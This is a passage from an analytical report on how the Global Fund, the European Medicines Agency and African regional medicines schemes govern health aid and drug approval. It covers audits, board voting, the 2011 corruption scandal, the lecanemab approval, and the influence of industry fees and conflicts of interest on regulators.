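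The Fund also hires a Local Fund Agent in each country, often an accounting firm, to verify spending and results on site. *Governance and Health Aid from the Global Fund* describes this independent check as one of several responses to known weaknesses of aid. An agent can find invoices that do not add up or a clinic that reports patients it does not have, but it may miss careful forgeries. Chang, Rusu and Kohler (2021) note in *The Global Fund* that after the 2011 corruption scandal, the Fund's Inspector General was considered its only safeguard against such risks that had worked as designed. This implies that the agents, who were supposed to catch problems earlier, had not.

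The Fund pays grants in instalments. The principal recipient reports its progress and requests the next payment, the agent checks the report, and the Fund rates the grant against agreed targets, such as the number of people on treatment. A poor rating can reduce or delay the money. For *Implementing Global Fund programs*, Wafula, Marwa and McCoy (2014) surveyed principal recipients in late 2012 and received answers from 115 of 315, in 69 countries. Three-quarters found the reporting system useful, but most thought the ratings did not reflect performance. The recipients had an interest in saying so, and nearly two-thirds did not reply. Still, paying for results gives people a reason to report selectively, and *Global health initiative investments and health systems strengthening* lists distorted information among the risks of this approach.

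### Who speaks in the coordinating mechanism?

Armstrong, Campbell White and colleagues (2019), in *Inclusive engagement for health and development or ‘political theatre’*, studied the committees in Malawi, Tanzania and Zimbabwe as they prepared requests in 2017. They interviewed 81 people and sat in on meetings. Zimbabwe consulted hundreds of participants over several months. Yet all three governments had already made the important choice outside this process, by following WHO's advice to offer HIV treatment to everyone at diagnosis.

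HIV treatment lasts for life, and most of the money for it came from abroad. In 2016 the Malawian government paid none of the cost of its HIV drugs, Tanzania's paid 5% and Zimbabwe's 10%. No committee could responsibly cut off hundreds of thousands of patients, so only a small part of the grant was open to debate. The participants did not see detailed figures on how much was open to debate at the start, and they drew up lists of priorities that cost far more than was available. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the process was in danger of becoming "political theatre".

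The Gates Foundation commissioned the research, and in Malawi and Tanzania some of the researchers also helped to write the requests. That involvement might have made them kinder to the process, so their criticism carries more weight. The evidence does not show that the countries chose badly. WHO's norm reached national policy quickly and many people received treatment, but the committee had little to do with either outcome.

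Membership can still make local groups more willing to speak. In Myanmar, a member from a local charity recalled staying silent at first because "we didn't dare to talk in front of the Chair", who was the minister. According to *Role of the Global Fund in national HIV/AIDS response in Myanmar*, local groups later became more confident, but one interview is not enough to show how often they changed a decision.

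Grant money complicates the members' independence. *Legitimacy in 21st-Century Polylateralism* (Lambin, Yeates and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a review of research on the Fund and interviews with officials and experts, cites a study of Peru in which civil society groups became less able to hold the government to its promises once they ran programmes themselves. Another study found that in India, UN agencies and the national AIDS organization dominated opaque decisions, and grassroots groups seldom won grants. Fund officials told Lambin and colleagues that some groups' proposals did not fit national strategy or current knowledge. That may be true, but a committee whose members compete for the same grant is badly placed to judge whether a proposal was rejected because it was weak or because members did not want it.

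### The cost of checking

Each check creates paperwork, often in addition to what the country already collects. The Fund's project reporting reportedly undermined national monitoring in Cambodia, Cameroon and Uganda, and *Global health initiative investments and health systems strengthening* describes how such parallel systems take staff, time and money away from existing ones.

In El Salvador, for example, outreach workers' clients signed one form to prove they had received condoms and lubricant, staff recorded the total on another, and a third tracked what left the storeroom. Some activists had little schooling or experience with computers, and some groups hired administrators to handle the paperwork. *A social systems analysis of implementation* suggests that part of this burden was a response to earlier misspending of the Fund's money. The forms may well have prevented theft, but they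 also took money and time meant for preventing HIV.

The burden grows when several funders do the same. In a February board paper, the Global Fund (2026) acknowledged that governments face a heavy burden in dealing with multiple institutions, funding cycles and reporting systems.

### From grants to national law

Although the Fund is not a regulator, Ooms and Hammonds (2016), in *Global constitutionalism, applied to global health governance*, argue that it makes policy, because a poor country that ignores the Fund's requirements gives up a great deal of money. The coordinating mechanisms are the clearest result. *The integration of the global HIV/AIDS response into universal health coverage* suggests that few countries would have created one if the Fund had not required it.

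That influence may end when the grant does. In Malawi, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, the committees are based on the Fund's guidelines rather than national law. Interviewees in Indonesia, where the government had already dissolved the national AIDS commission, doubted that their committee would survive without the Fund's money. Accepting a grant condition, as these countries did, is different from domestication, in which a state adopts a norm in its own law.

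The Fund's human rights programme aims at more lasting change, and comes closer than any of its other work to turning an international norm into law. Laws against sex work, drug use or gay sex can keep people away from clinics, and police may harass outreach workers who carry condoms or clean needles. In 2017 the Fund began Breaking Down Barriers, an initiative in 20 countries that pays for legal aid, training for police and health workers, and efforts to change harmful laws.

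There is little evidence that it has changed laws or policing. Evaluators have scored countries from 0 to 5 on how fully they run such programmes, but a score can rise because more police officers attended a course, even if they arrest as many outreach workers as before. Law reform is even harder to attribute, because when a parliament repeals a law that a funded group campaigned against, a court ruling, an election or local activists with no grant may have mattered as much.

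A convincing test of police training would compare arrests in districts where officers had taken the course with arrests in similar districts where they had not yet taken it. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to credit the Fund with paying people who work for legal change, but to leave open how much change would have happened without its funding.

### Twenty votes in two groups

The Fund's board has 20 voting members, each with one vote, and eight non-voting members, including WHO and the joint UN programme on AIDS (UNAIDS). The Global Fund's bylaws (2022) divide the voting members into two groups of ten.

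| Donor group | Votes | Implementer group | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | 8 | Governments of developing countries | 7 |
| Private foundations | 1 | NGOs from developing countries | 1 |
| Private companies | 1 | NGOs from developed countries | 1 |
| | | People living with or affected by the three diseases | 1 |

The board tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a motion needs two-thirds of those present in each group, which means seven votes out of ten when everyone attends. Any four members of either group can therefore block a decision. This gives donors a veto, as Lambin and colleagues emphasise, but it also gives one to the governments that receive grants, which hold seven seats, not the five that Lambin and colleagues count.

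The rule also limits what civil society can do. The two NGO members and the communities' member together have three votes. When all ten implementers are present, these three can block a decision only if at least one government joins them, while the seven governments can reach the group's required majority without them.

When the board decides without a meeting, it may treat a motion as approved unless four members of either the donor group or the implementer group object. But a motion to refuse funding stands unless four members of each group object, so all ten implementers could object to a refusal and still lose if fewer than four donors agreed with them.

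The communities' delegation had no vote when the Fund began but had gained one by 2004, according to *A concept in flux*. Few international bodies give patients a formal vote, and the Fund's claim to legitimacy depends heavily on doing so. WHO instead bases its claim on giving each member state one vote in its assembly, where charities and patients have none.

Ooms and Hammonds tried to compare the two systems by the voting weight of an average person. At WHO, where each country has one vote, a Belgian has about 30 times the weight of an American. At the World Bank, where votes follow shares, a Belgian has about 40 times the weight of a Nigerian. At the Global Fund, they put the widest gap among the countries they compared at only about four to one, again between Belgium and Nigeria.

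That last figure depends on the generous assumption that the vote of a shared board seat is divided among all the people in the countries that share it. Nigeria shared its seat with 21 other countries. If each seat's vote is instead split equally between its member countries, the average Belgian has roughly 75 times the voting weight of the average Nigerian. Ooms and Hammonds call their exercise purely mathematical, and it doesn't capture much of how a shared seat works in practice.

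African governments have asked for two more votes. Some critics reply that Africans already have a better voice through the NGO and communities' seats. The African Constituency Bureau objects that such groups cannot represent whole countries. Both sides have a point. A health minister can commit a national budget, which an activist cannot, but an activist can describe what happens to sex workers in police stations, which the minister may not want to hear about.

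Outsiders have less opportunity to object. The Fund publishes board papers only after each meeting, according to a guide by the campaign network GFAN (2025). People and organizations that the Inspector General audits can respond to the findings, but Lambin and colleagues found no general procedure through which citizens of a recipient country could challenge a board decision.

The votes also have limited power because donors decide for themselves how much to give. Ooms and Hammonds argue that two or three large donors could stop a decision by warning that they would leave. The United States has one vote in 20 at the Fund, and it had no seat on Gavi's board when it extracted promises from Gavi on thimerosal.

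### The 2011 crisis

The Inspector General's office, created in 2005, audits grants, investigates fraud and reports directly to the board. In 2010 it published several damaging country audits, and in January 2011 the Associated Press (AP) used them for a story that ran around the world. According to Chang and colleagues, the story described the misuse of $34 million in four countries, false documents, unexplained spending, and the theft of malaria drugs for resale. The AP reported that corruption had consumed as much as two-thirds of some grants.

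The Fund replied that its problems were no worse than those of other international organizations. By then it had paid out about $13 billion, so $34 million was about 0.3% of the total. But the auditors had examined only a small part of the spending, so the share stolen could have been higher. The figure of two-thirds is not a reliable guide to the whole either, since auditors tend to start where they suspect trouble.

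Sweden, Germany, Denmark and the European Commission froze their payments until the Fund could show that it was dealing with the problem. The board appointed a High-Level Panel led by Michael Leavitt, a former US health secretary, and Festus Mogae, a former president of Botswana. In September 2011 the panel's report called for changes including stronger governance, a new approach to risk and a new way of approving grants, and warned that the Fund might wither without them.

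The panel also criticised the board itself. The Inspector General, the Fund's internal watchdog, had found and reported the fraud, but the board's finance and audit committee lacked expertise and had failed to respond properly.

In November 2011 the board cancelled its eleventh funding round. Countries that had been preparing applications could ask only for money to keep essential services going. Many of them had no connection to the four countries that the AP had named.

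The Fund's board reorganized its committees in 2011 and 2016, and the Fund appointed a chief risk officer in 2012 and opened an ethics office in 2016. All board members declared their interests in 2019, up from 76% in 2014. In 2017 the Fund lowered its rating of three risks, including fraud in grants, from high to moderate. Chang and colleagues treat this as a sign that the reforms worked. However, the Fund assigned the rating itself, and a fall in the money that investigators try to recover can mean either that people steal less or that investigators detect less theft.

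### Did the Fund pay for publishing its audits?

The Fund's openness arguably counted against it. The AP built its story on reports that the Fund had chosen to publish. An organization that kept its audits secret, or did none, would have given reporters much less to work with. Donors then withheld money from the Fund, even though it had exposed the problem itself.

The scandal worsened a funding shortage that already existed. In October 2010, three months before the story, donors pledged $11.7 billion to the Fund, less than the $13 billion it had named as its minimum. The financial crisis was squeezing aid budgets, and Chang and colleagues give both the economy and the corruption reports as reasons for the cancelled round.

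Donors also came back, pledging $12 billion in December 2013, slightly more than in 2010, while the Fund was still publishing its audits. This suggests that its openness had not permanently damaged their trust.

The board dismissed the Inspector General in November 2012, saying that his performance was unsatisfactory. That autumn, the survey by Wafula and colleagues found that some of the recipients he audited were also unhappy with his office, though recipients may dislike an auditor who does the job well. Even if the board's stated reason was the real one, the next Inspector General would have seen that the board could remove the official whose reports had embarrassed it.

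On balance, the damage to the Fund was real but temporary. The penalty was poorly targeted, since a frozen contribution or a cancelled funding round hurts patients in well-run programmes as well as those in corrupt ones. Donors could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance how to respond to a bad audit, for example by stopping payment to the recipient concerned and keeping the rest of their contribution in place.

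### Less money and a new director

The Fund raises money every three years. Its latest round brought in $12.64 billion against a target of $18 billion, according to *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). The board has approved $10.78 billion in funding to countries for 2027–2029, and nearly every country will receive less than before.

In the 2027–2029 cycle, 61 disease programmes in 35 countries will receive their final Global Fund money, and another 21 in 12 countries are due to follow by the end of the next cycle, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026). The delegation is most worried about countries that criminalise the groups most at risk of HIV, where governments may not want to pay for services the Fund has been supporting. Aidspan, an independent observer of the Fund,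 reports that budget cuts have already closed some of these services in Uganda.

The Fund may keep some influence over a government after its last grant ends. In July 2026 the board agreed to let countries use their own money to buy medicines and tests through the Fund's bulk-purchasing system, even after they stop receiving its support, and to advance the cost to some that cannot pay immediately. Access to cheap, reliable drugs gives governments a good reason to stay in touch with the Fund, but only a weak reason to keep a coordinating committee or a legal aid programme.

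The Global Fund (2026) announced that its board had appointed Mark Dybul as executive director on 28 October 2026, for four years from early 2027. Dybul led the Fund from 2013 to 2017, during its recovery from the scandal, and before that ran the US government's AIDS programme. Sassmannshausen reports that, according to sources, the current US administration strongly supports him. The appointment needed two-thirds of each of the two voting groups, so US support alone could not have secured it.

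Dybul's view of the Fund's future is fairly close to what many African governments have been asking for. In an interview with Sassmannshausen (2026), *Dismissing Geneva Mergers, Global Fund’s Dybul Wants To Focus On Country Capacity*, he argued for building up national health systems rather than merging agencies in Geneva. He accepted that outside funding should fall, but said this would take time, and much longer in some countries than in others. The Accra Reset, an initiative led from the global South, wants international agencies to wind down overlapping functions within five to ten years. Dybul said the board would decide what this meant for the Fund.

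### Working with Gavi, and the wider reform

The heads of Gavi and the Global Fund set up a joint task force in June 2025. It began by comparing how the two organizations work in 12 areas, from grant applications to office services. A full merger was among the ideas under discussion, but by December 2025 Gavi's board and the Fund's committees had told the task force to give it low priority and look for practical benefits to countries.

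Gavi pays for malaria vaccines while the Global Fund pays for bed nets and malaria drugs, often in the same districts. Both also fund health systems, and each requires its own national committee. The task force compared the two committees' members in five countries and found few people who sat on both. A health ministry may therefore have to explain one malaria plan to two committees and report on it twice.

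By July 2026 the task force had settled on five areas for cooperation, including malaria, health systems and reducing countries' administrative work, according to a Global Fund board paper (2026). At the July meeting, many of the Fund's board members wanted to start with tuberculosis, since new vaccines would bring Gavi into tuberculosis work, which the Global Fund has long financed. Several also asked for a joint plan with deadlines and measurable targets. Five countries, including Malawi and Ethiopia, are already testing shared management units or aligned grant cycles. These trials should be judged by whether health ministries there end up writing fewer reports.

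WHO's member states are pursuing a broader reform. In May 2026 they created a separate 25-member task force drawn from governments, the UN, the World Bank and health funds including Gavi and the Global Fund. It must present options by May 2027 for dividing responsibilities more clearly and making the organizations more accountable. Seitz, in *The battle for global health supremacy*, doubts that much will change. The states ruled out mergers and new mandates from the start, and a similar plan in 2019 produced new coordination structures but only some of the promised improvements.

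The membership of the new task force also departs from the Global Fund's practice. Civil society organizations have no seat on it and will only be consulted. The communities that won a vote on the Fund's board two decades ago will have no vote on the task force as it drafts options that could change what the Fund does.

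## How does the European Medicines Agency turn shared assessment into binding decisions, and does industry money sway it?

Unlike Gavi and the Global Fund, which work through money, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) works through law. Once the EU authorises a medicine on the agency's advice, the authorisation is valid in all 27 member states, including any whose own regulator disagreed. The agency opened in 1995 and now works under the EU's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), most of which a new law will replace in December 2028.

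### One medicine, from application to decision

Lecanemab is a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. In its main trial, it modestly slowed decline but caused brain swelling or small brain bleeds in some patients. The Japanese company Eisai applied to the EMA in January 2023. Eisai had to use the central procedure, which is compulsory for new drugs against cancer, HIV, neurodegenerative diseases and some other conditions, and for most biotechnology products. National regulators still approve most generic medicines.

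The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use does the scientific work. Each member state appoints one member, usually from its own medicines regulator. For every application, the committee picks two members as rapporteur and co-rapporteur, who each lead a team of assessors, mostly from a national regulator. According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, the two teams assess the evidence and write their reports independently, noting any problems the company must address. By day 120, the committee sends the company a list of questions.

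The clock stops while the company prepares its answers. If serious doubts remain after day 180, the company may have to defend its application in person, according to *What should you know about EU and US Drug Approval?*. The committee must give its opinion by day 210, but with the pauses an assessment usually lasts about a year, and lecanemab's took 18 months.

In July 2024 the committee recommended refusal because it judged that the drug's small benefit did not outweigh the risk to the brain. Eisai asked for a re-examination, as any applicant may. In November the committee recommended approval for a narrower group of patients, which excluded people with two copies of a gene variant that greatly raises the risk of bleeding.

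The agency cannot authorise a medicine itself. The European Commission has 67 days to turn the committee's opinion into a legal decision, and it must first put a draft to representatives of the member states. This step is normally a formality. With lecanemab, however, the Commission asked the agency to consider new safety reports, and the agency confirmed its opinion. The representatives then failed to reach the majority needed to support or block the draft, so the decision fell to the Commission, which authorised the drug in April 2025, 27 months after the application.

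The EU has now shortened these time limits in a reform of its medicines laws, which Parliament approved on 25 November 2026. The reform enters into force on 23 December, but most of it applies only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

| Stage | Now | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's opinion, standard | 210 days | 180 days |
| Committee's opinion, accelerated | 150 days | 150 days |
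| Commission's decision | 67 days | 46 days, as the Commission proposed |

*New regulations for the centralised procedure* (Berntgen, 2024), which described the reform while it was still a proposal, gives the figure of 46 days. On its figures, the total falls from 277 days to 226. The time saved by the accelerated route, which is meant for medicines of major public health interest, falls from 60 days to 30.

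The shorter limit gives assessors less time, since the company's pauses do not count toward it. According to RAPS's *Euro Convergence regulators discuss new pharma legislation, AI and more*, Marta Marcelino of Portugal's medicines regulator called 180 days a "very demanding task" and asked companies for help. Regulators will be able to stop a review within its first 90 days if the data are not ready. The reform also cuts the agency's scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, which EMA expects to free up scientific staff. EPTRI, a network for research on children's medicines, worries that the agency will lose its permanent specialists in that field.

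After approval, national authorities do most of the policing. The authority of the country where a company makes or imports a medicine inspects the site, and the other member states accept its findings. The agency coordinates inspections and collects reports of side effects. Under the reform it may also inspect factories outside the EU when member states ask it to.

Penalties are less certain. The Commission can fine the holder of a central authorisation up to 5% of its EU turnover. In 2012 British inspectors found that Roche had not checked about 80,000 reports from a US patient programme for possible side effects. The Commission opened a penalty case and closed it in 2017 without a fine.

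### Why national regulators accept the result

National regulators have reason to trust an EMA opinion because their own staff wrote it. The agency expects to pay these regulators €240.4 million for this work in 2026, or 39% of its budget, according to EMA's *Funding*. The money helps keep expertise in national offices, but better-staffed regulators lead more of the assessments and so gain more experience.

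The decision is also binding, unlike the recommendations of the regional medicines bodies in Africa and the Caribbean. A committee member who loses the vote can publish a dissent, but that member's country must still accept the authorisation. The agency's advice therefore needs no separate domestication in each state. (The reform consists of a regulation, which applies directly, and a directive, which each state must write into its own law.)

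National governments still control prices and what their health systems pay for. Lecanemab went on sale first in Austria and Germany, months after the Commission had authorised it across the EU. The reform lets a member state ask a company to supply its patients with an authorised medicine, but it will not determine who pays.

Companies can challenge decisions in the EU courts. Judges check whether the authorities followed the procedure, gave adequate reasons and avoided obvious errors, but they do not repeat the scientific assessment. In 2002 an EU court cancelled the withdrawal of several slimming drugs, partly because the committee had changed its view of them without new evidence. The Court of Justice upheld the result on a narrower ground. In 2024 it annulled the refusal of Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, because an outside expert whom the committee consulted had ties to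 a rival product. Industry ties can therefore bias a decision against a company as well as in its favour.

The political scientists Thomas Gehring and Sebastian Krapohl argued in 2007 that the agency owes much of its independence to the way the Commission and the member states control each other. The agency is formally weak because it only advises. But to reject an opinion, the Commission would need reasons that governments accept, and a government that wanted to protect a national company would have to persuade other governments. Each side can expose favouritism by the other, so both usually find it easiest to accept the agency's opinion as long as it is scientifically sound.

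This resembles Guston's account of a boundary organization with two principals, and the lecanemab case fits it well. The Commission queried the opinion and member states were divided, but the opinion survived. However, Gehring and Krapohl's argument mainly explains independence from governments, and drug companies are not among the two principals. If the agency, the Commission and most member states all came to favour industry a little too much, none of them would have a strong reason to object.

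### Rules that companies help to write

A company needs to know years in advance which tests the agency will expect. Many of those expectations come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which regulators and drug industry associations from Europe, the United States and Japan founded in 1990. Before then, a company might have had to repeat animal studies or trials for each market because the rules differed.

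Regulators and company scientists draft an ICH guideline in a joint working group. The regulators then approve a draft for public comment, and only regulators can adopt the final text. In the EU, the EMA's committee then adopts it as the agency's own guideline. An applicant may depart from the guideline but has to justify doing so. ICH's rules on good clinical practice, which cover how to run a trial and protect its participants, have more force because EU law requires those who run trials to take account of them.

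The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in the early 2000s that this arrangement had loosened safety testing. They said company and government scientists presented cheaper or shorter tests as scientific progress despite weak evidence that these tests protected patients equally well. Defenders argue that harmonised rules avoid needlessly repeating tests on animals and volunteers, that company scientists know the tests best, and that regulators make the final decision.

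The length of animal studies illustrates the dispute. In 1998 ICH settled on nine months for long-term toxicity tests in animals other than rodents, usually dogs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had generally wanted 12 months, so American practice became less strict. European law already accepted six months and continued to do so. The guideline therefore supports the critics' case in the United States but does little to support it in Europe.

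ICH reorganised in 2015 and has since admitted regulators from many more countries. Patient groups can comment on draft guidelines, but they still have no role comparable to industry's when drafting begins. Companies' early role gives them an opportunity to shape what the EMA later treats as good science. Judging whether they have captured the process requires comparing the content of each guideline with the rule it replaced.

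### Who pays the agency

The EMA's budget for 2026 is €615.5 million, of which about 91.5% comes from fees and 8.2% from the EU. The fee share rose from 20% in 1995 to 75% in 2010 and 89% in 2022, according to *From FDA to MHRA* (Demasi, 2022), a BMJ investigation that compared the agency with five other regulators.

| Regulator | Budget from industry fees | Decisions that approved a new medicine | Approvals through fast tracks, 2020 |
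|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 50.5% | 83% | 16% |
| United States | 65% | 69% (drugs), 29% (biologics) | 68% |
| Japan | 85% | Not disclosed | 26% |
| United Kingdom | 86% | 98.5% | 36% |
| EU | 89% | 88% | 50% |
| Australia | 96% | 94% | 20% |

The regulators that depend most on fees approve a somewhat larger share of applications. Five usable cases are too few to explain why, and regulators count decisions differently. In the EU, for example, a company that expects a refusal can withdraw its application before the committee gives an opinion, which raises the approval rate. The use of fast tracks does not follow the same pattern. The United States relied on them most, and Australia, whose regulator gets the highest share of its funding from fees, used them less than most.

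The rules for setting fees may matter more than the share of the budget that fees provide. In the United States, Congress renews the fee law every five years, after the FDA has negotiated performance goals with industry. Courtney Davis, a sociologist at King's College London, told Demasi that this was "the worst kind of arrangement" because companies can shape the agency's priorities directly. EU law sets the EMA's fees, which must reflect costs under a deal described in Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament seal a compromise*. Companies can lobby over the law, but they cannot offer the EMA more money for a quicker answer.

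A company also pays the application fee whether or not its medicine is approved, but annual fees come only from authorised medicines. EMA's *Budget 2026* (2025) puts annual fees for human medicines at €270.8 million, compared with €200.1 million for assessing applications and related services. Annual fees, including those for veterinary medicines and safety monitoring, make up about 56% of all fee income. The agency therefore gains income from each approval and loses income from each withdrawal, although a single medicine has little effect on its budget.

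Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, argues that medicines agencies need public funding to be independent. Davis would accept either taxes or a levy on drug companies. A levy paid into a general fund would weaken the link between an agency's decisions and its income. But a legislature can withdraw tax funding, as Congress did with the US Office of Technology Assessment.

### Do fees, deadlines or personal ties change decisions?

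Most of the research is American, partly because the US fee law of 1992 allows a comparison of drugs approved before and after it. Ernst Berndt and colleagues made that comparison in 2005 and found that reviews had become much faster, with no significant change in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

Evidence against deadlines is stronger but disputed. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems afterwards. The Canadian researcher Joel Lexchin told Demasi that reviewers may have feared losing fee income if they were late. FDA staff challenged the data. Reviewers might also leave the most difficult drugs until last, which would produce a similar pattern without financial pressure.

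The EU's review clock can stop while a company answers questions, which should reduce deadline pressure. Researchers can test this under the new 180-day limit by checking whether medicines that the committee approves close to day 180 later need more safety warnings than similar medicines approved earlier in the review. If they do, the concern about deadlines will apply to Europe too.

Personal ties have the clearest measured effect. Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied 15 years of votes on the FDA's advisory committees and found that members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with about 52% for members generally. Those with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. In an earlier study, Peter Lurie and colleagues recalculated the votes at 76 FDA meetings without the members who had conflicts of interest.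 Support for the drug usually fell, but the majority did not change at any meeting. Biased votes may therefore rarely decide the outcome, although they could when a committee is closely divided.

There is less direct evidence on the EMA. Mwango Kashoki and colleagues, who worked for the EMA and the FDA, compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications between 2014 and 2016 and found that the final decisions matched in 98% of cases. This counts against the idea that the EMA's greater reliance on fees makes it much more lenient. The EMA was stricter on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Its committee recommended refusal in December 2021, six months after the FDA had approved the drug against the advice of its own outside experts.

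Comparing two agencies that both depend on industry fees cannot reveal a bias they share. In 2017, Davis and colleagues instead examined the evidence for the cancer drugs that the EMA backed between 2009 and 2013. Of 68 approved uses, 39 reached the market without evidence that the drug lengthened life or improved its quality. This low standard of proof suits manufacturers, but it also suits patients who have no other treatment and would accept uncertainty to get a drug early, so the finding does not show that industry money is the cause.

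The studies offer evidence that exclusive personal ties have a real but limited effect, that deadlines may have an effect, and that the share of an agency's budget that comes from fees has little measurable effect. The last finding is weak reassurance, because every large regulator now relies on fees and researchers have no comparable fee-free agency to study.

### Leaving for industry

Thomas Lönngren, the agency's executive director for ten years, left at the end of 2010 and began advising the drug industry. EU staff rules require former officials to report new jobs for two years after leaving, and Lönngren told the agency of his plans only days before he left. The agency's board raised no objection at first, but it restricted what he could do after campaign groups complained.

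The European Parliament had no power to punish Lönngren, but it could withhold approval of the agency's accounts. In May 2011 it postponed approval of the 2009 accounts, citing the agency's handling of conflicts of interest, and approved them only in October. A year later it also delayed approval of the 2010 accounts. The agency tightened its conflict-of-interest rules over the same period.

Lönngren's departure alone does not establish that the agency's decisions were biased while he ran it. American figures suggest that moves from regulator to industry are common. Demasi reports that nine of ten former FDA commissioners from 2006 to 2019 took roles linked to drug companies. Demasi also cites a study which found that more than a quarter of the FDA staff who approved cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010 had left to work or consult for the industry. Neither figure measures whether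 those people had been more lenient than colleagues who stayed.

### Advice before the application

The EMA also helps companies prepare. Its guidance recommends that they meet the agency and the rapporteurs about seven months before applying. Companies can buy scientific advice much earlier, for example on how to design a trial. This advice can prevent badly designed trials that would waste patients' time and give regulators no useful evidence, but it can also mean that an assessor judges a trial they helped to plan.

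Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into these contacts in 2017. She closed it in 2019 and recommended that the agency separate, as far as possible, the people who advise on a medicine from those who later evaluate it. She also wanted the agency to publish the advice once the medicine was on the market. The agency agreed to be more open but warned that a strict separation could exclude the few specialists in a rare disease.

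Joakim Regnstrom and colleagues found in 2010 that applicants who followed the agency's advice were more likely to win approval. This could mean the advice leads to better trials, or that assessors are more lenient toward plans they have endorsed. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing applications assessed by the people who gave the advice with applications assessed by others.

### Declared interests and open data

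Committee members and experts must declare their financial interests, and the agency publishes the declarations. Nobody with a current job at a drug company can serve on a committee, and members with recent ties to a company usually cannot take part in decisions on its products for three years. In Demasi's comparison, 3% of the EU committee members who reviewed COVID-19 vaccines had declared financial conflicts, against 32% in the United Kingdom, 50% in Australia and 75% in Japan. Because the rules differ, these percentages partly reflect what each regulator asks its members to declare.

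The agency's record on clinical data is better evidence of independence, because it acted against drug companies' wishes. In 2007 two Danish researchers asked for the trial reports on two slimming drugs. The agency refused, citing commercial confidentiality, until the Ombudsman took the researchers' side in 2010. The agency then began to release such reports on request, and the companies AbbVie and InterMune sued it. In 2016 it started publishing reports on newly approved medicines without being asked. It suspended most of this publication in 2018 because of its move to Amsterdam and resumed it in 2023.

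Published reports let outsiders check the agency's reasoning, but they contain the company's analysis of its own trial. At the time of Demasi's investigation, only the American and Japanese regulators routinely obtained individual patient records, which allow a regulator to redo the calculations. The EU reform provides for companies to submit raw data with their applications, so the agency will be able to check more of the analysis itself, though it will have 30 fewer days to do so.

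## What can regional medicines agencies achieve when each state keeps the final decision?

Regulators in Africa and the Caribbean have borrowed part of the European method without the shared law behind it. Experts from several national offices assess a medicine together and write one report, but nobody can turn it into a decision that binds all the states. Each state decides whether to register the medicine so that a company can sell it there. If a state does nothing, the medicine stays off its market.

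The arrangement appeals to states because they give up little legal power and many have very few experts. Burundi's regulator has 33 staff for 13 million people, and only two inspect factories, according to *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)*. Uganda's regulator has 400 staff and 37 inspectors.

### One application in southern Africa

The ZaZiBoNa scheme is named after Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, whose regulators launched it in Windhoek in October 2013. All four had backlogs of applications and struggled to keep trained staff. The Southern African Development Community absorbed it in 2015. According to *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*, all 16 member states now belong, but only nine can assess applications and inspect factories well enough to be active members.

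Suppose a company wants to sell a generic HIV drug in Zambia, Namibia and Zimbabwe. It applies to all three regulators at the same time and pays each one's fee, because no regional law allows a single application. Two regulators act as rapporteur and co-rapporteur, as at the EMA, and assessors from all the active members discuss their report. The group sends the company one list of questions and gives the three regulators one recommendation, which none of them has to follow.

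By December 2021, ZaZiBoNa had assessed 333 applications, with a median of 12 months to a recommendation, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*. *Evaluation of the Performance of the South Africa Regulatory Agency* compares ZaZiBoNa's target of 330 days with South Africa's median time for approving new active substances, which was almost five times as long. The comparison favors ZaZiBoNa because it sets a target against an actual result. ZaZiBoNa also mostly handles generics, which are easier to assess because the company only has to show that its product matches an existing one.

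The time from a scientific conclusion to a formal authorisation also varies widely between countries. *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines of Countries* gives a target of 14 days for this step in South Africa, under 30 in Namibia, Tanzania and Zambia, and 60 in Zimbabwe, which first lets the company respond. In Mozambique the step took more than 180 days. Patients there could wait months longer than patients in Zambia for a medicine the same assessors cleared on the same day.

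### The wait after the recommendation

More detailed figures on this delay come from the East African Community's scheme, which began in 2012. Seven regulators take part, one each from Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda, South Sudan and Uganda and two from Tanzania (mainland and Zanzibar). *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* (Mashingia et al.) reports that joint sessions considered 83 applications and recommended 36 medicines. The median time from application to joint decision was 372 days, of which companies used 170 to answer questions. After about ten years, the scheme had reviewed 202 products and recommended 107.

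Mashingia and colleagues also report that national assessment times for products that went through the joint process fell from about 24 months to 8–14 months between 2012 and 2017. The size of the gain is uncertain. The joint stage alone took a median of just over a year, which leaves little time for a national stage within 14 months, so the two figures probably cover different products or different parts of the process. Companies may also have chosen the joint route for their best-prepared applications.

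The scheme is weakest at the national stage. All five authorities studied took much longer than its 116-day target to grant an authorisation, according to *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities*. Even the letter telling a company the result usually took longer than its 30-day target because it needed several levels of official sign-off.

Every applicant surveyed for *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* reported delays in receiving national authorisations. The rules allow three months after a joint recommendation, but some companies waited more than a year. Many concluded that it was quicker to apply to each country separately. This threatens the scheme because it is voluntary, and regulators can share work only on applications that companies submit through it.

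The regulators are more positive. In *Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the East African Community*, they credit the scheme with shared workloads, a pool of expert reviewers and quicker access to medicines. Both groups' views reflect their own interests. A company mainly wants fast authorisation, while a small regulator also gains trained staff, whom it keeps even if a particular medicine arrives late.

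Funding is another weakness. WHO's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025) describes joint assessments in Africa as irregular because they depend on donors. Companies cannot plan around assessments that happen only when funding is available.

### Fifteen Caribbean states and one full-time officer

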